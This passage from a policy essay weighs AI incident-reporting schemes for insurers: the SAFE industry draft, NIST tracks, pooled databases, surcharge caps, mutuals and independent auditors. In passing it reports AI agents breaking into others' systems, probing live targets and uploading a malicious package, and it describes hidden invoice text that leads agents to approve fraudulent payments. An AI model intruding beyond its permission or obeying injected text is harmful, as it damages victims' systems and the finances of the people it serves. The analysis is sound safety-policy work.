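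They also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, since no one group sees everything. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different aviation workers. One study estimated that the agency learned of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of those reports and added details to another 7%. But airline pilots reported at most a quarter of the closest helicopter encounters near Washington. A bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass that a mechanic or airport worker can find later, while a near miss in the air leaves nothing behind. A blocked transfer also leaves nothing behind unless software records it.

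The most ambitious industry proposal came after the intrusions of summer 2026. On August 4, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and analysts would look for recurring failures (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). Contributors to the draft included Cisco, Nvidia and Hugging Face.

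SAFE does better than the state laws on the first two questions. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft covers certain near misses and invites deployers as well as developers to join. Members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would have to send a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary facts within 30 days "when appropriate". Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers.

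SAFE would have covered Anthropic's intrusions, because a model's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse a failure to report. But SAFE concerns security, and an agent that attaches the wrong bank details to an invoice hasn't broken into anything, so the accounting firm could join without ever having to report such an error.

Critics have focused on the fourth question. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, quotes a line in the draft under which "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". SAFE members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and details of its credentials and permissions, all of which a lawyer could demand in a later lawsuit.

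Aviation's immunity wouldn't solve this problem either, because it binds only the FAA, and pilots are shielded from lawsuits mainly because NASA removes their names. SAFE would instead have companies keep detailed evidence of events, some of which did real damage. A company that expects a lawsuit must usually preserve relevant evidence anyway, so the extra legal risk comes mostly from near misses that nobody would otherwise have sued over.

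Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, raises a different objection in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. SAFE's participating companies would run it, with governments only as observers, whereas NASA neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. Accascina wants individual reports kept confidential and their lessons made public, with narrow exceptions, because a closed group could start treating embarrassment as a safety reason for secrecy. Insurers should want this too, because the group may not include them.

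Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. That may be true of companies that helped to design the system. One precedent is the protected incident sharing that the nonprofit MITRE (2024) launched with help from more than 15 companies. But security teams don't face a higher premium for sharing warnings with each other, and a deployer's finance department may be less willing to share reports that could raise its premium.

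### Databases that insurers could use

Trout and colleagues propose a database run by the insurance industry. Insurers would pool incident data from public sources and from their policyholders, as a group of cyber insurers already does through the company CyberAcuView, and reinsurers would encourage a standard format. Trout and colleagues also want the government to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST.

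Insurers normally guard their claims data because it helps them price better than their rivals. Trout and colleagues point out that AI data loses value quickly because models change so fast, which gives insurers less reason to keep it to themselves. Pooling claims data has worked in medicine, where the Closed Claims Project collected data from malpractice claims and used it to develop better practices. Trout and colleagues credit those practices with helping to cut deaths sharply and make insurance easier to get.

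But those claims had already closed, so the doctors had much less to lose from sharing them. Insurers can pool only what their customers tell them, and deployers mostly don't report near misses to them. If 20 insurers each know of three near misses, their shared database will have 60 entries, but they still won't be able to calculate a reliable rate from it.

CSIS proposes two incident-reporting tracks at NIST. In the first, companies would voluntarily report routine incidents in return for confidentiality and a safe harbor. In the second, a new statute would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and could protect those reports from lawsuits and public-records requests. Actuaries could then estimate how often AI fails in each industry. Unlike the state laws, this plan would cover many deployers.

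The voluntary half of the CSIS proposal is harder to set up than CSIS suggests when it writes that no legislation is needed. NIST isn't a regulator and can't promise on its own that a state attorney general or an injured customer won't use a report. NASA could rely on the FAA not to use reports against the people who filed them, but no single agency has comparable power over AI deployers. Without a statute, NIST could offer to remove names, which might be enough for many near misses, but it could offer little immunity.

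Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will solve the problem. According to CSIS's summary of their study of cyber insurance, they think regulators should require standardized AI incident data instead of waiting for insurers to collect it. The interviews about lawyers and cyberattacks, which they also worked on, support this view, since cyber insurers settled for phone calls instead of written reports.

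If a mandate covers only what companies have recorded, some will record less, so it would also have to specify which logs they keep. It could also produce far more reports than anyone can read. If a million businesses used AI agents and each averaged 0.2 wrong drafts a year, as in the earlier pricing example, they would file 200,000 reports a year, more than a thousand times the number that US nuclear plants filed in 2024. A regulator could handle a monthly count from each business, but it couldn't have an engineer study every event.

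Some reports could come from people outside the company. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes standard forms on which users and independent researchers would describe flaws in AI systems. A coordination center would pass each report to the developers and deployers it affects. These outsiders don't pay the company's insurance premium, so the risk of raising it wouldn't discourage them from reporting. However, an outsider who discovers that an agent obeys hidden instructions in an invoice can't see how many such invoices a particular firm has blocked.

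### How sensitive the data is

Like Trout and colleagues, CSIS argues that AI incidents are easier to share than cyberattacks, because the security concerns "mostly do not apply to AI". For example, it says a report that an AI system invented a medical code or approved a fraudulent invoice would help attackers less than news of an unpatched software flaw.

The medical code is a good example, but the invoice is a poor one. If hidden text led the agent to approve the invoice, a detailed report would contain that text, and a criminal could paste it into other invoices. According to the Stanford proposal, a weakness in one AI system is often present in similar ones. A published account of one firm's near miss could therefore endanger other firms, including some that use a different model.

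Several of the 2026 intrusions also revealed ordinary security weaknesses. A full report on the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded would explain how a scanning company's system exposed working credentials. Leading AI developers already treat such information as sensitive. *Progress Update*, from their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the legal and technical arrangements under which members exchange vulnerabilities and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Under the Illinois text, officials must likewise omit from their public reports anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity.

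CSIS is probably right about most incidents, because mix-ups and invented facts are far more common than break-ins, but it is wrong about many of the incidents that could lead to the largest losses. An insurer can do without the dangerous details of these incidents. It can update an event tree from a report that says "Hidden text in an invoice got past the software check, and the bank's call stopped the payment," without seeing the hidden text. Insurers also need to be careful about publishing statistics, because a table showing that one brand of payment check missed far more than the others would be as useful to thieves as to underwriters.

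### Ways to weaken the premium penalty

None of these schemes would remove a deployer's main financial reason to stay silent. In the earlier example, a payment company with a $1 million premium would pay a 15% surcharge for three years, or $450,000 in total, if it disclosed a serious near miss. Staying silent had an expected cost of $287,500, even if the company accepted that the near miss had revealed extra risk. The table shows how different remedies would change the cost of disclosure.

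| Remedy | Cost of disclosing | Can the insurer use the company's own record? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $450,000 | Yes, if the company discloses it |
| Insurers see only pooled data from 1,000 similar companies | About $450 | No |
| A reporting credit worth 10% of the premium | $150,000 | Yes |
| A complete ban on surcharges for disclosed near misses | $0 | No |
| A cap of 9% on such surcharges | $270,000 | Partly |
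| A mutual with five equal owners | $450,000, but silence costs up to $90,000 more | Yes |
| Automatic access to logs | $450,000, without the option of silence | Yes |

In a data pool, an independent body collects the reports and gives insurers only totals for each type of business. The extra $450,000 is spread over 1,000 companies. This nearly removes the penalty for reporting but provides no reward, so companies would report only if it were easy or compulsory. Reporting to the pool also wouldn't count as telling the insurer, so a company would keep its legal duties to disclose information at renewal unless the law creating the pool changed them.

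If only companies with near misses receive a credit for reporting, the credit just makes their surcharge smaller. Paying for each report would be worse, because an AI agent can produce trivial near misses with almost no effort. To raise the reporting rate, it makes more sense for an insurer to give a discount to any company that keeps a log and lets auditors check samples of it, whatever the log contains.

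A ban on surcharges for reporting AI near misses has a rough precedent in home insurance, where some US states restrict insurers from penalizing customers who ask about a possible claim but never file one. The ban would also have to cover renewals and exclusions, or the insurer could drop the customer. But under such a ban, insurers would have to keep selling cover below cost to companies they knew to be dangerous, and many have already shown that they would rather exclude AI from their policies.

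Capping the surcharge is a better compromise. If silence costs $287,500, disclosure is cheaper at any surcharge below about 9.6%. At 9%, the insurer would recover 60% of the cost of the added risk and would still hear about the event. The 9.6% limit assumes a 50% chance that the insurer would discover concealment after a claim. If the chance were 20%, silence would cost $115,000 and the cap would have to be below 3.8%.

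Mutual insurance gives customers a reason to report near misses because they share the insurer's losses. If one of five owners hides a near miss and the mutual therefore collects $450,000 too little, that owner bears $90,000 of the shortfall. With 1,000 owners, its share would be $450, so ownership alone would hardly affect its decision to report. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for developers of frontier models. There are few enough of these developers for shared losses to matter, and they could inspect one another as nuclear utilities do. Thousands of small accounting firms would need another incentive to report honestly.

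With automatic access to logs, the company no longer decides whether to report a near miss. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with the developers of the main models to track how policyholders use AI and monitor their controls. Since three developers supply most deployments, a few agreements could cover much of the market.

These developers can see how much a firm uses a model, so they can supply the exposure figure that incident counts lack. But they usually can't see whether a payment went through. In the accounting firm's case, the developer would see a draft with a bank account number, and the firm's software would find that the number was wrong. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that an agent's "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools, has access to everything the agent does and could serve as its flight recorder. An insurer would therefore want counts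 from the harness and the payment check as well as from the developer. The insurer wouldn't need the invoices, which contain clients' private data.

This is the closest to the motor insurers' method, and companies that expect bad counts can avoid it in much the same way. Anyone who sues the company can also still obtain its log, even if the insurer promises never to raise the premium.

### Anonymity and individual prices

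Anonymous reports are easier to get than named ones, but they don't show which company is dangerous. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each near miss signals an added 1 in 20,000 chance of a $20 million loss, which raises the firm's expected annual losses by $1,000. Nine hundred careful firms have two near misses each a year, and 100 careless firms have 52 each.

If every firm reports anonymously, the insurer counts 7,000 near misses and can calculate that it needs $7,000 per firm, but it can't tell which firms are careful. Charging every firm $7,000 collects the right total, but each careful firm pays $5,000 too much and each careless one pays $45,000 too little. A rival that could identify the careful firms would offer them a lower price, leaving the first insurer with the careless firms, which cost $52,000 each to insure.

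If reports name the firms and are honest, the insurer can charge careful firms $2,000 and careless firms $52,000. But a careless firm can then save $50,000 a year by reporting only two near misses. If all 100 careless firms do this, the insurer counts 2,000 near misses, charges everyone $2,000, and collects $5 million less than it needs. Its prices are then worse than they were without names, because it no longer knows even the average risk.

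An insurer can reduce the temptation to hide near misses by giving the firm's own record less weight, as in the formula for experience rating, though this makes the price somewhat less accurate. If the weight is 20% and firms report honestly, careful firms pay $6,000 and careless ones pay $16,000. Hiding 50 near misses then saves $10,000 instead of $50,000. A firm that expects concealment to cost it $20,000 on average would hide near misses under full individual pricing but report them at the 20% weight.

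It could also collect both kinds of data. Anonymous reports would give it the total for the class, and named counts would help it divide that total among firms. If the named counts totaled 2,000 and the anonymous reports 7,000, it would know that firms were hiding most of their near misses from it, though not which firms. That comparison would work only if firms had no reason to hide near misses from the anonymous system too.

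Another option is to let an independent auditor read each firm's logs, including the names and details, and tell the insurer only whether the firm's rate was low, average or high. This would protect clients' data and keep damaging accounts of incidents out of the insurer's files, although the firm's own logs would still exist. A careless firm would still face a higher premium, so the auditor would have to take the counts directly from the software instead of asking the firm for them.

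CSIS, whose study had funding from the nonprofit that developed the idea, reports that a Connecticut pilot will let the state license up to five independent verification organizations from July 2027. These organizations, which could do this work, will check whether particular AI deployments meet safety goals set by the state. Participation is voluntary, and passing the check carries defined weight as evidence in civil lawsuits. That gives deployers a legal reason to let an outsider examine their systems, which they have so far lacked when insurers ask about near misses.
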